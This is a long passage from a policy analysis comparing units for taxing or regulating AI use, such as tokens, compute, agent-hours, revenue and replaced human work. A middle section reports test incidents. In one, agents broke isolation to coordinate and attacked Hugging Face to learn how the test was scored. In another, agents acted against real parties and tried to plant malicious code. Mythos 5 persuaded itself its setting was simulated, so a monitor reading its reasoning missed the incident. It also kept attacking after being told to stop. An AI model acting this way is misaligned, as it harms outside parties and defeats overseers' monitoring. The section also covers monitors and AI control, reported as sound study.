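| Tax per automated job | Share of jobs that AI took over | Avoids it unless officials trace the work | Avoids it unless officials set a baseline | Leaves no earlier jobs to compare |

Outsourcing is the most troublesome of these because it is so common. A shop might close its accounts department and hire a bookkeeping firm that does the extra work with AI agents and dismisses nobody. Together they have automated the department, but neither has directly replaced its own workers with a machine. Under Oberson's design, the bookkeeping firm would owe the tax unless it was abroad.

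### Disclosure bills

Several American bills would require or invite reports on AI and jobs without charging anyone. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced one of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025, and Representative Sara Jacobs is among the sponsors of the House version. Major companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor every quarter, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). CIO Dive says they would count layoffs "largely" due to AI and report them within 30 days of the quarter's end.

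Under a test like that, a company could report no AI layoffs even if AI accounted for 40% of the reason for each of ten layoffs, although the total effect might be four jobs. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting* adds that companies would also report hiring, retraining and positions they left unfilled because of AI. Counting unfilled positions captures some of the replaced work that a layoff count misses. But a company can easily keep a vacancy out of the count by never approving it, and a firm founded without staff has no unfilled positions to report.

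The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476), which Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate with Senator Ted Budd in April, would collect usage data instead. AI providers and their large customers could send the Department of Labor totals of AI use by broad activity, such as writing or coding, and by place, age group and date. The data would go into a public database resembling a national version of Anthropic's index.

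Participation is voluntary, and the bill forbids federal agencies to draw any adverse inference from a refusal, so a firm can avoid reporting by declining, without having to prove anything. The bill also excludes systems that a company designs mainly for its own internal use, so the data wouldn't include a bank that had automated its back office with its own model. Participants may not submit data about particular employers. If a participant knowingly submits false figures, the Secretary of Labor can ask a court for an injunction, but the bill sets no fine.

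These limits make the data useless for calculating a tax bill, which is probably a strength, because a provider that owes nothing and appears in no ranking has less reason to adjust its figures in its own favour. The sample would still be skewed if companies with reassuring numbers were the most willing to share them. S. 4476 would also set up a working group to publish better official data on age and occupation together. Those data would help with payroll studies even if no AI company took part.

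Foushee and Casar's bill, the AI Workforce Impact Study Act, would leave it to researchers to estimate what would have happened without AI. It would give the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, a year to estimate the jobs lost and gained because of AI since 2022. The office could compare similar firms and occupations, as the payroll studies do, and would have no stake in the result.

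States have gone further than Congress. Giella reports that California's SB 951, signed in September 2026, will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, starting in July 2027, and that the state will publish quarterly totals. A Connecticut law with a similar question on layoff notices took effect in October. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows that the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in August.

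New York's employee threshold works against the bill's purpose. A company that does the work of 200 people with 40 employees and a thousand AI agents would not have to report, while a traditional rival with 200 employees would. A threshold based on sales would cover both.

### Tying the rate to national unemployment

Lawmakers can avoid all these estimates by using the national unemployment rate instead, as H.R. 10044 does to trigger increases in its tax rates. Government statisticians already publish it monthly from a household survey. No firm can change it noticeably, and nobody has to prove what would have happened without AI.

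The unemployment rate works well as a trigger for extending benefits, because the cause of unemployment hardly matters for that purpose. Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would let people draw unemployment benefits for 52 weeks when the rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

A tax on AI depends more on knowing what caused unemployment, and the national rate can fall even while employers are cutting jobs. In November 2026, American employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The jobs figure comes from a separate survey of employers, so the two figures can differ by chance. The unemployment rate also falls when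 people stop looking for work. If five people in a workforce of 100 are looking for jobs, unemployment is 5%. If one of them gives up, it becomes four out of 99, or about 4%, although nobody has found a job. The broader measure in H.R. 10044 would count some of these people, but not a bookkeeper who retires early because nobody will hire her.

A tax tied to the national unemployment rate also gives an individual firm almost no reason to change its plans. If a company replaces 1,000 bookkeepers and none of them finds other work, American unemployment rises by about 0.0006 percentage points. Any resulting tax increase falls on every AI company covered by the law, including those whose products replaced no workers. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate too much because each one bears only a small share of the loss it causes, and such a tax would barely change that share.

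## How well each unit tracks dangerous use

Some of the harm that governments worry about has nothing to do with jobs. An AI agent might break into a company's computers, or a chatbot might help someone make a poison. The risk of putting a model to use then depends on what the model can do, how freely it acts, who has access to it, what safeguards are on, and how much it runs. A rough formula shows how these fit together:

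expected damage = number of tasks × chance that a task goes seriously wrong × damage when it does

How much a model runs determines the number of tasks it does, while its ability, freedom, access and safeguards determine how likely each task is to cause damage and how much. Suppose a translation service handles a billion requests a year, and one of them causes $10,000 of damage. A security-testing agent with open internet access and no filters does 100 tasks, and one in 20 causes $100,000 of damage. The agent's expected damage is $500,000, which is fifty times the translation service's, from one ten-millionth as many tasks.

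Most of the five units measure little except how much models run. Operation counts slightly reflect a model's ability, since larger models use more operations per token. Agent-hours exclude ordinary chatbots, so they partly reflect how freely models can act. Estimates of human work replaced also depend on what a model can do. None of the five shows whether anyone has switched off a model's safeguards.

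### Two incidents in July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July 2026 when some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used internally. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of it.

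Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. UK AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination that the developers don't sell.

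A regulator that had collected all five readings beforehand would have seen roughly this:

| Unit | OpenAI's tests | UK AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Computing operations | Part of a very large company total | A tiny amount |
| Tokens | Many, if the rule counted internal use | Few |
| Agent-hours | Tens of thousands of agents launched for one test | 122 runs |
| Revenue | None | Little or none |
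| Human work replaced | Perhaps none, if nobody would have paid people to do it | Perhaps none |

Agent-hours would have given the best hint of dangerous use at OpenAI, but a regulator couldn't have used them to distinguish this test from a harmless one of the same size. Revenue was useless in both cases, because tests and internal use earn nothing. A company-wide revenue threshold could have identified OpenAI as a large developer, but it wouldn't have shown which of the company's thousands of experiments to look at.

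Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports UK AISI's figures on unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. If all the runs were about the same length, a levy on volume would have been 23% higher for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Mythos 5 had nine times as many runs with unsanctioned actions. One such run is too few to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's rate precisely, but the gap is hard to explain by the number of tokens.

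Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The incidents involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, or 70 to 238 agent-hours in total. A levy of 10 cents per agent-hour would have raised at most $24. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also tested the filters on one of its public models and found that they would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. Switching on those filters would hardly change the token count.

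UK AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" as well as from deliberate misuse of public models. Units based on sales don't count the use of agents inside the company that developed them.

### Which harms grow with volume

Someone who wants help with a poison may need only one good answer. If that answer takes 5,000 tokens, a levy of 50 cents per million tokens adds a quarter of a cent to its price. Volume matters only in that more users bring more attempts. Suppose a service receives 10 billion questions a year, of which 100 lead to serious misuse. A filter that stops 99% of those would leave one, while a levy that reduced total use by a tenth might leave nearly all 100, because people with a strong motive are the least likely to be put off by the price.

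Junk content is different because it makes money only in bulk. A million web pages of 1,000 tokens each would cost $200 to write with a model that charges 20 cents per million tokens. If each page earned 0.05 cents from advertising, they would bring in $500. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens would add $500 in costs, and the pages would no longer be worth writing.

Large-scale fraud also needs volume, but it earns far more per token. A million scam messages of 300 tokens each would incur a levy of $150. If 20 people lost $1,000 each, the levy would be less than 1% of the $20,000 the fraudster took.

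*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, proposed a similar idea for junk email, in which a sender's computer would have to complete a small calculation for each message. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), by Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton, found that a calculation hard enough to stop spammers would also burden many legitimate senders, partly because spammers could use hijacked computers. Fraudsters could likewise avoid a token levy by using stolen accounts or open-weight models. Email and phone companies can count the messages someone sends, which tracks the harm more closely than a token count does.

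Volume of use matters most when the danger is slow economic dependence on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, without any attack, as institutions came to need them less. No single task is dangerous in that case, so a running total of use is the right kind of measure.

Tokens are still a crude way to measure dependence. A hospital's marketing office might use a hundred times as many tokens as the system that schedules surgery, yet the hospital could manage without the marketing. Hours of human work replaced are a better guide, especially when compared with the hours the remaining staff work. If AI replaces 8,640 hours of human work a year at the bookkeeping firm, and the one bookkeeper left works 2,000, she could take over less than a quarter of it in a long outage, even if she dropped everything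 else. A rough trend across an industry, from reports or surveys, would be enough to warn a regulator, without an exact figure for each firm.

### How many copies can run

Loss of control, in which agents act against their developers' wishes and the developers can't reliably stop them, depends only partly on the volume of use. A single agent was enough to produce the worst case in UK AISI's test. But METR found that the agents at Hugging Face together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. Having many agents also made it harder to review what they had done. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

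One argument for counting computing is that it limits how many copies of a model can run at once:

copies = operations per second / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second for each copy)

A thousand of the chips in the invoice example, at 40% utilisation, could run about 40,000 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters if each copy handled 50 tokens a second. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this kind of reasoning in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) to estimate that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. A regulator that knew a country's total inference capacity would have an upper limit on the number of agents running there, whatever the companies reported.

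But that ceiling of 40,000 copies on a thousand chips is too high to prevent much dangerous use. By the same arithmetic, 700 agents need only about 18 chips, or 180 if the model is ten times as large, and any data centre that serves ordinary customers has many more. The distilled model would also raise the ceiling tenfold, to 400,000 copies.

The number of copies also doesn't show what each one can do. A thousand agents that sort invoices are less worrying than one that can hack into a bank. If agents managed to rent or steal computing elsewhere, the extra copies they ran there wouldn't appear in their developer's total. Only a cap limits the number of copies, since a company willing to pay a levy can run as many as its chips allow.

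Calculating how many agents a company's chips could run seems more useful for planning than for taxation. If the chips could run 40,000 agents but the company's monitoring system could follow only 5,000, a regulator would have good reason to ask how the company would monitor the other 35,000.

### Charging for caution

Unfortunately, a levy on volume also taxes safety work, which uses tokens and computing too. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's provider has a second model check the agent's work for signs of trouble. The job used two million tokens, but 1.2 million were cached text the agent had resent, so the monitor needs to read only 800,000.

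Adding a monitor would raise the charge under a levy of 50 cents per million tokens from $1.00 to $1.40. If the monitor is a tenth the size of the main model, a levy on operations would rise by only about 10%, since the main model does little computing for cached text. A levy on human hours wouldn't change, because the monitor doesn't match any invoices.

Tokens are therefore a particularly bad unit for anyone who wants providers to use small, cheap monitors. At 20 cents per million tokens, this monitor costs 16 cents to run, and a per-token levy would add 40 cents. A 3% levy on the value of its tokens would add half a cent, which is unlikely to change anyone's decision.

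Testing and investigation can use far more. METR estimates that its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits for running models. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. If each review took 20,000 tokens, the same 50-cent levy would have cost Anthropic $92,000. The company could easily afford that, but a rival that never looked for incidents would have paid nothing.

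A per-token levy also gives providers a reason to shorten their models' reasoning. An agent that works out whether it has permission to open a file uses more tokens than one that opens it without checking. Shorter reasoning would also leave less for a monitor to read.

Longer reasoning isn't always more careful, though. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with several models. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack also included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to read models' reasoning would have missed one of its own incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning included a persuasive argument that its surroundings were simulated. A levy that discouraged this kind of reasoning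 would not have made the agent more dangerous.

### Exemptions for safety work

Lawmakers could exempt monitoring and testing, but providers would have a reason to apply those labels too broadly. For example, a second model that checks invoices for arithmetic errors improves the product, but a provider could call it a safety monitor. Faivre and Cen suggest credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks, but warn that these add problems of definition and enforcement and could encourage gaming.

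If the government gave a credit for each token of monitoring, providers would profit from monitors that used more tokens than they needed, much as the HFC-23 factories profited from waste gas, while a credit for each problem caught would let them profit from false alarms. A flat allowance would be harder to abuse but would achieve little. If every provider could leave out 10% of its tokens as safety work, they would all claim the full 10%, and the levy would in effect fall from 50 cents to 45.

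An exemption for outside testers is easier to defend. An inspector could compare the provider's records with those of testers such as UK AISI and METR. These testers also don't profit from the provider's sales, although METR accepts free credits from companies it examines. A provider might still try to pass off customers as testers, but a short public list of approved testers would prevent this.

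Reporting rules should cover safety tests even if a levy exempts them. The attack on Hugging Face, UK AISI's incident and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, so a reporting rule that excluded tests would not have covered any of them.

### Volume as a reason to look closer

A government could use volume only to decide which models to examine, then base their providers' duties on what the examination finds. The EU's AI Act already contains parts of this design. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria in Annex XIII. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is only presumed to have high impact capabilities.

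Annex XIII lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used for training
- the kinds of input and output
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says that the decision to designate a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk should rest on an overall assessment of several criteria, so it need not depend on a single number. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that only one of these criteria is connected to compute. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

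The criteria can therefore cover a model that every count of volume would miss. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) argues for designating ESM3, a biology model whose training took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. The argument shows that the Commission has the power to designate ESM3, but showing that the model is dangerous would still take an evaluation.

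Of the annex's criteria, the business criterion comes closest to measuring use. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This threshold ignores how much each business uses the model, so 10,000 shops that each ask one question a month would meet it, but 9,000 banks that run agents day and night would not. It would be a poor basis for a tax, but it is tolerable as a reason to look closer, because the presumption concerns only one of the criteria and mistakes can be corrected in the assessment.

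The annex has a serious weakness. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) finds it unclear what, apart from the figures for business users and parameters, would lead the Commission to designate a model. The Commission doesn't seem to consider clarifying this urgent, since the internal note reported by LexisNexis listed the criteria for systemic risk among the matters to set aside in 2026.

The other weakness is internal use. The definition quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models may not have covered it. Either way, it would have had no registered business users.

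### Rates weighted by assessed risk

A government that still wanted to charge for volume could multiply the charge by a risk weight:

charge = volume × base rate × risk weight

Suppose assessors gave a weight of 0.2 to a chatbot without tools, 1 to an agent with its filters on, and 20 to an agent with open internet access and its filters off. At a base rate of 50 cents per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $100 for the chatbot, $500 for the first agent and $10,000 for the second.

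Banking regulators have used risk weights since the Basel agreement of 1988, which required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their weighted loans. A typical mortgage had a weight of 50% and a loan to any company had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed $40,000 of capital for a $1 million mortgage and $80,000 for a $1 million company loan. This meant a bank could lend to a riskier company at a higher interest rate without holding more capital. Later rules let large banks calculate weights with their own models, but regulators stopped trusting that the results were high enough and eventually agreed on a floor of 72.5% of the standard calculation.

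AI providers would have the same incentive to obtain a low weight, and some models may be harder to assess. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its weight will be too low to reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

Asking the model wouldn't solve this. The researchers added up to 16 clues that the software project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When questioned separately, Mythos 5 then usually said that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run they observed. Even when explicitly told not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. An assessor who relied on its answers would have given it far too low a weight.

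Even an accurate weight might produce a charge too small to change behaviour. If UK AISI's 122 runs had used 20 million tokens each, the charge at the highest weight would have been $24,400. A government institute would probably have paid that and run the test anyway. The weight would do more good if it determined duties, such as keeping agents offline, monitoring tests live, or getting approval first. UK AISI has since decided that internet access must be justified each time, and is introducing live monitoring.

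One assessment before release isn't enough either. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, went through a 24-hour review before Anthropic's staff could use it widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The think tank would therefore put more weight on gradual release, live data and repeated authorisation.

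An incident could also prompt a new assessment, however few tokens it involved. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. If each logged incident raised a provider's charges, providers would have a reason to leave incidents out, so penalising concealment would be safer than charging for incidents.

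A regulator could lower a model's weight after a new assessment, as well as raise it. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. A regulator might give the later models a lower weight per token, although Anthropic says doubts about the simulation leave it unsure how worrying the 30% figure is.

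## One workload under five units, and rules that combine them

A model's risk weight and the volume it multiplies can both change from year to year, even if customers notice no difference in the service. An invented example shows how far measurements in different units can diverge. A company runs its own AI model and sells customer support at 50 cents a case. In year 1 its agents handle a million cases. Each case takes three minutes and 20,000 tokens, which would sell for $2 per million, and the model has 100 billion active parameters. A person earning $25 an hour would have needed ten minutes per case.

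In year 2 the company switches to faster chips and a smaller model that reasons at greater length. The new model has 25 billion active parameters and uses 60,000 tokens per case. Those tokens would sell for 40 cents per million, and a case takes one minute. The number of cases, the price per case and the human time stay the same.

The table shows the workload measured in each of the five units. Tokens have two rows because a levy can apply to their number or to their market value. The last column assumes that a government sets the rate for each row to collect exactly $15,000 in year 1, then keeps that rate unchanged.

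| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change | Charge in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations (FLOP) | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | −25% | $11,250 |
| Tokens, by number | 20 billion | 60 billion | +200% | $45,000 |
| Tokens, by market value | $40,000 | $24,000 | −40% | $9,000 |
| Agent-hours | 50,000 | 16,667 | −67% | $5,000 |
| Revenue | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 | $15,000 |
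| Human hours replaced | 166,667 | 166,667 | 0 | $15,000 |

The highest charge in year 2 is nine times the lowest, although the company did the same work for the same customers. Revenue is steady only because the example keeps the price at 50 cents. If competition had halved the price, revenue and the charge on it would have halved too. Human hours would have stayed at 166,667, assuming someone would otherwise have paid a person to handle every case.

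### The same work at the proposed rates

The rates politicians and executives have proposed differ much more than this. The table applies four of them, including Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens, and adds the payroll tax the government would have collected on the replaced wages. The electricity figure is based on the same chip as the invoice example.

| Charge | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
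| 50 cents per million tokens | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 2% of the value of tokens | $800 | $480 |
| 3% of revenue | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $34 | $25 |
| 15.3% payroll tax on replaced wages | $637,500 | $637,500 |

In year 2, the levy of 50 cents per million tokens comes to $30,000 on tokens worth $24,000. The company could afford it because the tokens are a small part of what it sells, but a provider that sold only those tokens would owe more than its total sales. Digital Today reports that Cuban would exempt open-source models, so switching to one might remove the charge.

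The amount the 3% levy raises depends on whose sales count as AI revenue. If the support company bought its tokens from a separate provider, and only the provider's sales counted, the levy would raise $1,200 in year 1 and $720 in year 2.

The payroll tax combines the employer's and the worker's shares of Social Security and Medicare, on wages of about $4.2 million. To replace the lost payroll tax, a levy on the AI company's revenue would need a rate of 127.5%. That is more than the company's entire revenue, because it charges much less than the workers it replaces were paid.

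The customers pay $500,000 for work that would have cost $4.2 million in wages, so their profits could rise by almost $3.7 million. At 21%, the corporate tax on that would be about $770,000, unless competition made them pass the saving on in lower prices. The payroll figure is a maximum, since some of the replaced workers would find other jobs and pay the tax there. Those who did not would also stop paying income tax, which the table leaves out.

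### Three ways to measure falling prices

A government could try to correct for this drift by adjusting the rate every year in line with the price of AI. But estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

The fastest estimated decline in cost comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

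The cost of a result depends on how many tokens it takes as well as the price of each token. Suppose an old model needs 10,000 tokens at $10 per million to answer a question, and a new one needs 2,000 tokens at $5 per million. The price of a token has halved, but the cost of the answer has fallen by 90%, from 10 cents to 1 cent.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of AI performance falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and that it falls faster for mathematics than for games. None of their benchmarks tests customer support, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

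Customers don't necessarily spend less, either. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the leading models rose because they were bigger and reasoned for longer. The support company's token cost per case fell from 4 cents in year 1 to 2.4 cents in year 2, much less than 13-fold, because the new model uses three times as many tokens.

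Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the list prices of tokens from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from month to month, fell by about 7% a year. But if a new model is twice as good as an old one and both cost $2, this index records no change. Zhu therefore also built a hedonic index, which uses regression to estimate how the price changes for a model of constant ability. That index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

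Zhu could not establish from the data that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. This doesn't refute Epoch's estimate, because Zhu had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data, and had to use counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 for every earlier month.

### Indexing the rate

The rate of an indexed levy would change very differently depending on which of these measures the law named. The next table shows what the support company would owe on its 60 billion tokens after one adjustment to a year 1 rate of 50 cents per million tokens.

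| Index | Fall in a year | New rate per million | Charge in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indexing | None | 50 cents | $30,000 |
| Matched models (Zhu) | 7% | 47 cents | $28,000 |
| Constant ability (Zhu) | 40% | 30 cents | $18,000 |
| Company's own token price | 80% | 10 cents | $6,000 |
| Cost of a benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% | 3.8 cents | $2,300 |

The right index depends on what the levy is meant to hold constant. Indexing to the company's own token price keeps the levy at 25% of the value of its tokens, but a percentage levy would do the same with less paperwork. To keep the charge per support case constant, officials would have to lower the rate as the number of tokens per case rises. That number tripled, so the rate would fall to 16.7 cents and the company would owe $10,000 again. But officials would need a separate index for each kind of work, since the number of tokens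 needed to answer a customer and the number needed to write a program may change at different speeds.

Statistical agencies already publish price indices that no single company controls, but an index of AI prices might still not be neutral, because it could depend on which benchmarks it used. When Zhu left out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but two of his three methods showed prices falling much more slowly. AI companies would want an index that fell quickly, because it would lower their tax, so they would have good reason to argue about the choice of benchmarks.

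Prices also move in jumps. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index came in two months, February and September 2025, when several new models entered the market. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. A yearly adjustment could therefore leave the levy too high for months after a group of new models appeared. A monthly adjustment would track prices better, but providers would find it harder to quote a price for a year-long contract.

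### Charging the higher of two readings

H.R. 10044 deals with unreliable readings by charging the higher of two amounts. A company that lowers only one reading still owes at least the amount based on the other. This protects the government, but a company's bill can still rise when only one reading does. If a law charged the higher of 50 cents per million tokens and 3% of revenue, the support company would owe $15,000 in year 1, based on its revenue, and $30,000 in year 2, based on its tokens.

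The company would then have a reason to cut its token count to 30 billion, where both formulas give $15,000. Cutting further would save nothing unless it also reported less revenue.

Taking the higher amount also turns random errors into overcharging. Suppose both formulas should give $15,000, but each is equally likely to come out 20% too high or 20% too low, independently of the other. The company pays $18,000 three times out of four and $12,000 otherwise. On average it pays $16,500, or 10% too much, although neither formula is biased.

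A second reading may become less accurate once money depends on it. In 1987, the United States began counting part of the profit companies reported to shareholders when calculating their minimum tax. Several studies found that the affected companies reported lower profits that year, although Choi, Gramlich and Thomas argued in a 2001 re-examination that flaws in the studies' methods could explain much of the effect. A token log a provider now keeps for billing and planning could likewise become less useful for both.

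Thresholds can also combine readings, using either "and" or "or". California's SB 53 joins its training and revenue thresholds with "and", so a developer can avoid most of the safety duties by staying below either one. If the law used "or", a developer would have to stay below both, but the law would also cover companies with high revenue and no advanced model. "And" therefore suits a rule meant to spare small companies, and "or" suits a rule meant to be hard to avoid.

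### Defaults and scheduled reviews

Carbon regulators use default values when a company submits no reliable figures. Defaults limit concealment, but they can also become outdated. If officials had set a default of 20,000 tokens per support case in year 1 and never updated it, the company could withhold its log in year 2 and pay $10,000 at Cuban's ceiling instead of $30,000.

Someone therefore has to review the defaults, rates and thresholds, and the hard part is deciding how often. In the example, the 50-cent levy rises from 25% of the tokens' value to 125% within a year. If the token price fell steadily and officials reset the levy to 25% every quarter, it would never go much above 37%. But officials would have to collect new prices and defend the new rate four times a year, and companies would have to update their billing systems just as often.

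A review date doesn't guarantee a change. The American federal tax on petrol stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon for three decades after 1993 because Congress never agreed to raise it. British law scheduled rises in fuel duty, but governments cancelled them year after year from 2011. Inflation left both taxes too low in real terms. A per-token levy would instead become too high if it stayed the same while token prices fell, so the companies paying it would probably press for a review.

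Making the levy expire unless lawmakers renew it would force a decision. That suits an experimental tax better than one that pays for permanent jobs, because those jobs would depend on each renewal. Lawmakers could also let an agency adjust the rate within legal limits, for example by no more than half in any year. In the example, halving the levy would still leave it at 25 cents per million tokens, or 63% of their price, so tight limits would make it harder for the agency to keep the levy in line with the market.

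Reviewers should avoid setting a company's future rate from its own past readings, because the company could inflate them by wasting tokens. Using an industry average gives each company much less influence over its rate, though the reduction is smaller where one or two providers account for most of the market.

### A separate unit for each purpose

Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, argued in the 1950s that a government generally needs at least as many policy instruments as it has independent targets. A single charge on tokens can't be set at the right level for the power grid, public revenue and lost jobs unless the same rate happens to suit all three.

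Osmonbekov reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for taxing AI companies partly on their data centres' energy use and investing the money in workers. In the example, electricity use falls by a quarter while the amount of human work replaced stays the same, so an electricity tax would raise less money for the same number of displaced workers. This would matter if Warren wanted the revenue to keep pace with job losses, but it need not matter if she wants the tax to discourage electricity use and funding workers is only a way to spend the revenue.

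With separate units, the support company might pay a few dozen dollars on its electricity and $15,000 on its revenue, and report its agent-hours and serious incidents without paying anything on them. If its chips became more efficient, only the electricity charge would fall. Officials could also correct one rate without changing the others.

The drawback is more paperwork and more disputes over what each unit covers. A company might have to keep an electricity record for one agency, audited sales figures for another and agent logs for a third. Collecting the electricity charge from this company would almost certainly cost more than the $34 it raised, unless the utility added it to an existing bill. Legislators who approve each charge separately may also not notice that the combined charges have made some uses of AI unprofitable.

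### Why readings bunch below a threshold

Exempting small companies would avoid much of that paperwork, but the exemption needs a threshold, and a badly designed one gives companies a reason to stay below it. Suppose a company owes 3% of all its revenue once that revenue exceeds $10 million. At $10 million it owes nothing, and at $10.1 million it owes $303,000. If it makes a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of sales, the extra $100,000 in sales earns it $20,000 and costs it $303,000 in levy. Its revenue would have to reach about $11.8 million before its profit after the levy matched its profit at $10 million. A company that expected to sell $10.5 million would do better to turn customers away or delay some invoices until January.

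Economists call such a jump a notch, and have found that companies and people cluster just on its favourable side. Manufacturers pay the American "gas guzzler" tax on each new car they sell that is rated below 22.5 miles per gallon. The tax starts at $1,000 per car and rises in steps to $7,700 as the rating gets worse. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found unusually many models with ratings just good enough for a lower tax and unusually few that barely missed.

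Small changes to a car can improve its rating by a tenth of a mile per gallon, so the carmakers had not necessarily cheated. But the tax made that tenth worth far more for some cars than for others. If the tax had risen smoothly over the same range, every tenth would have been worth about $70 per car, and carmakers would have had as much reason to improve a car rated 22.0 as one rated 22.4.

Japan's fuel-economy rules had a different kind of notch. Targets got easier in steps as cars got heavier, so a carmaker could sometimes qualify for an easier target by adding a little weight. Koichiro Ito and Sallee estimated that about a tenth of cars had gained weight for this reason, by an average of 110 kilograms. Extra weight makes a car use more fuel, which the rules were meant to reduce. An AI rule that allowed larger models more electricity per task could likewise reward a provider for adding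 parameters that its customers didn't need.

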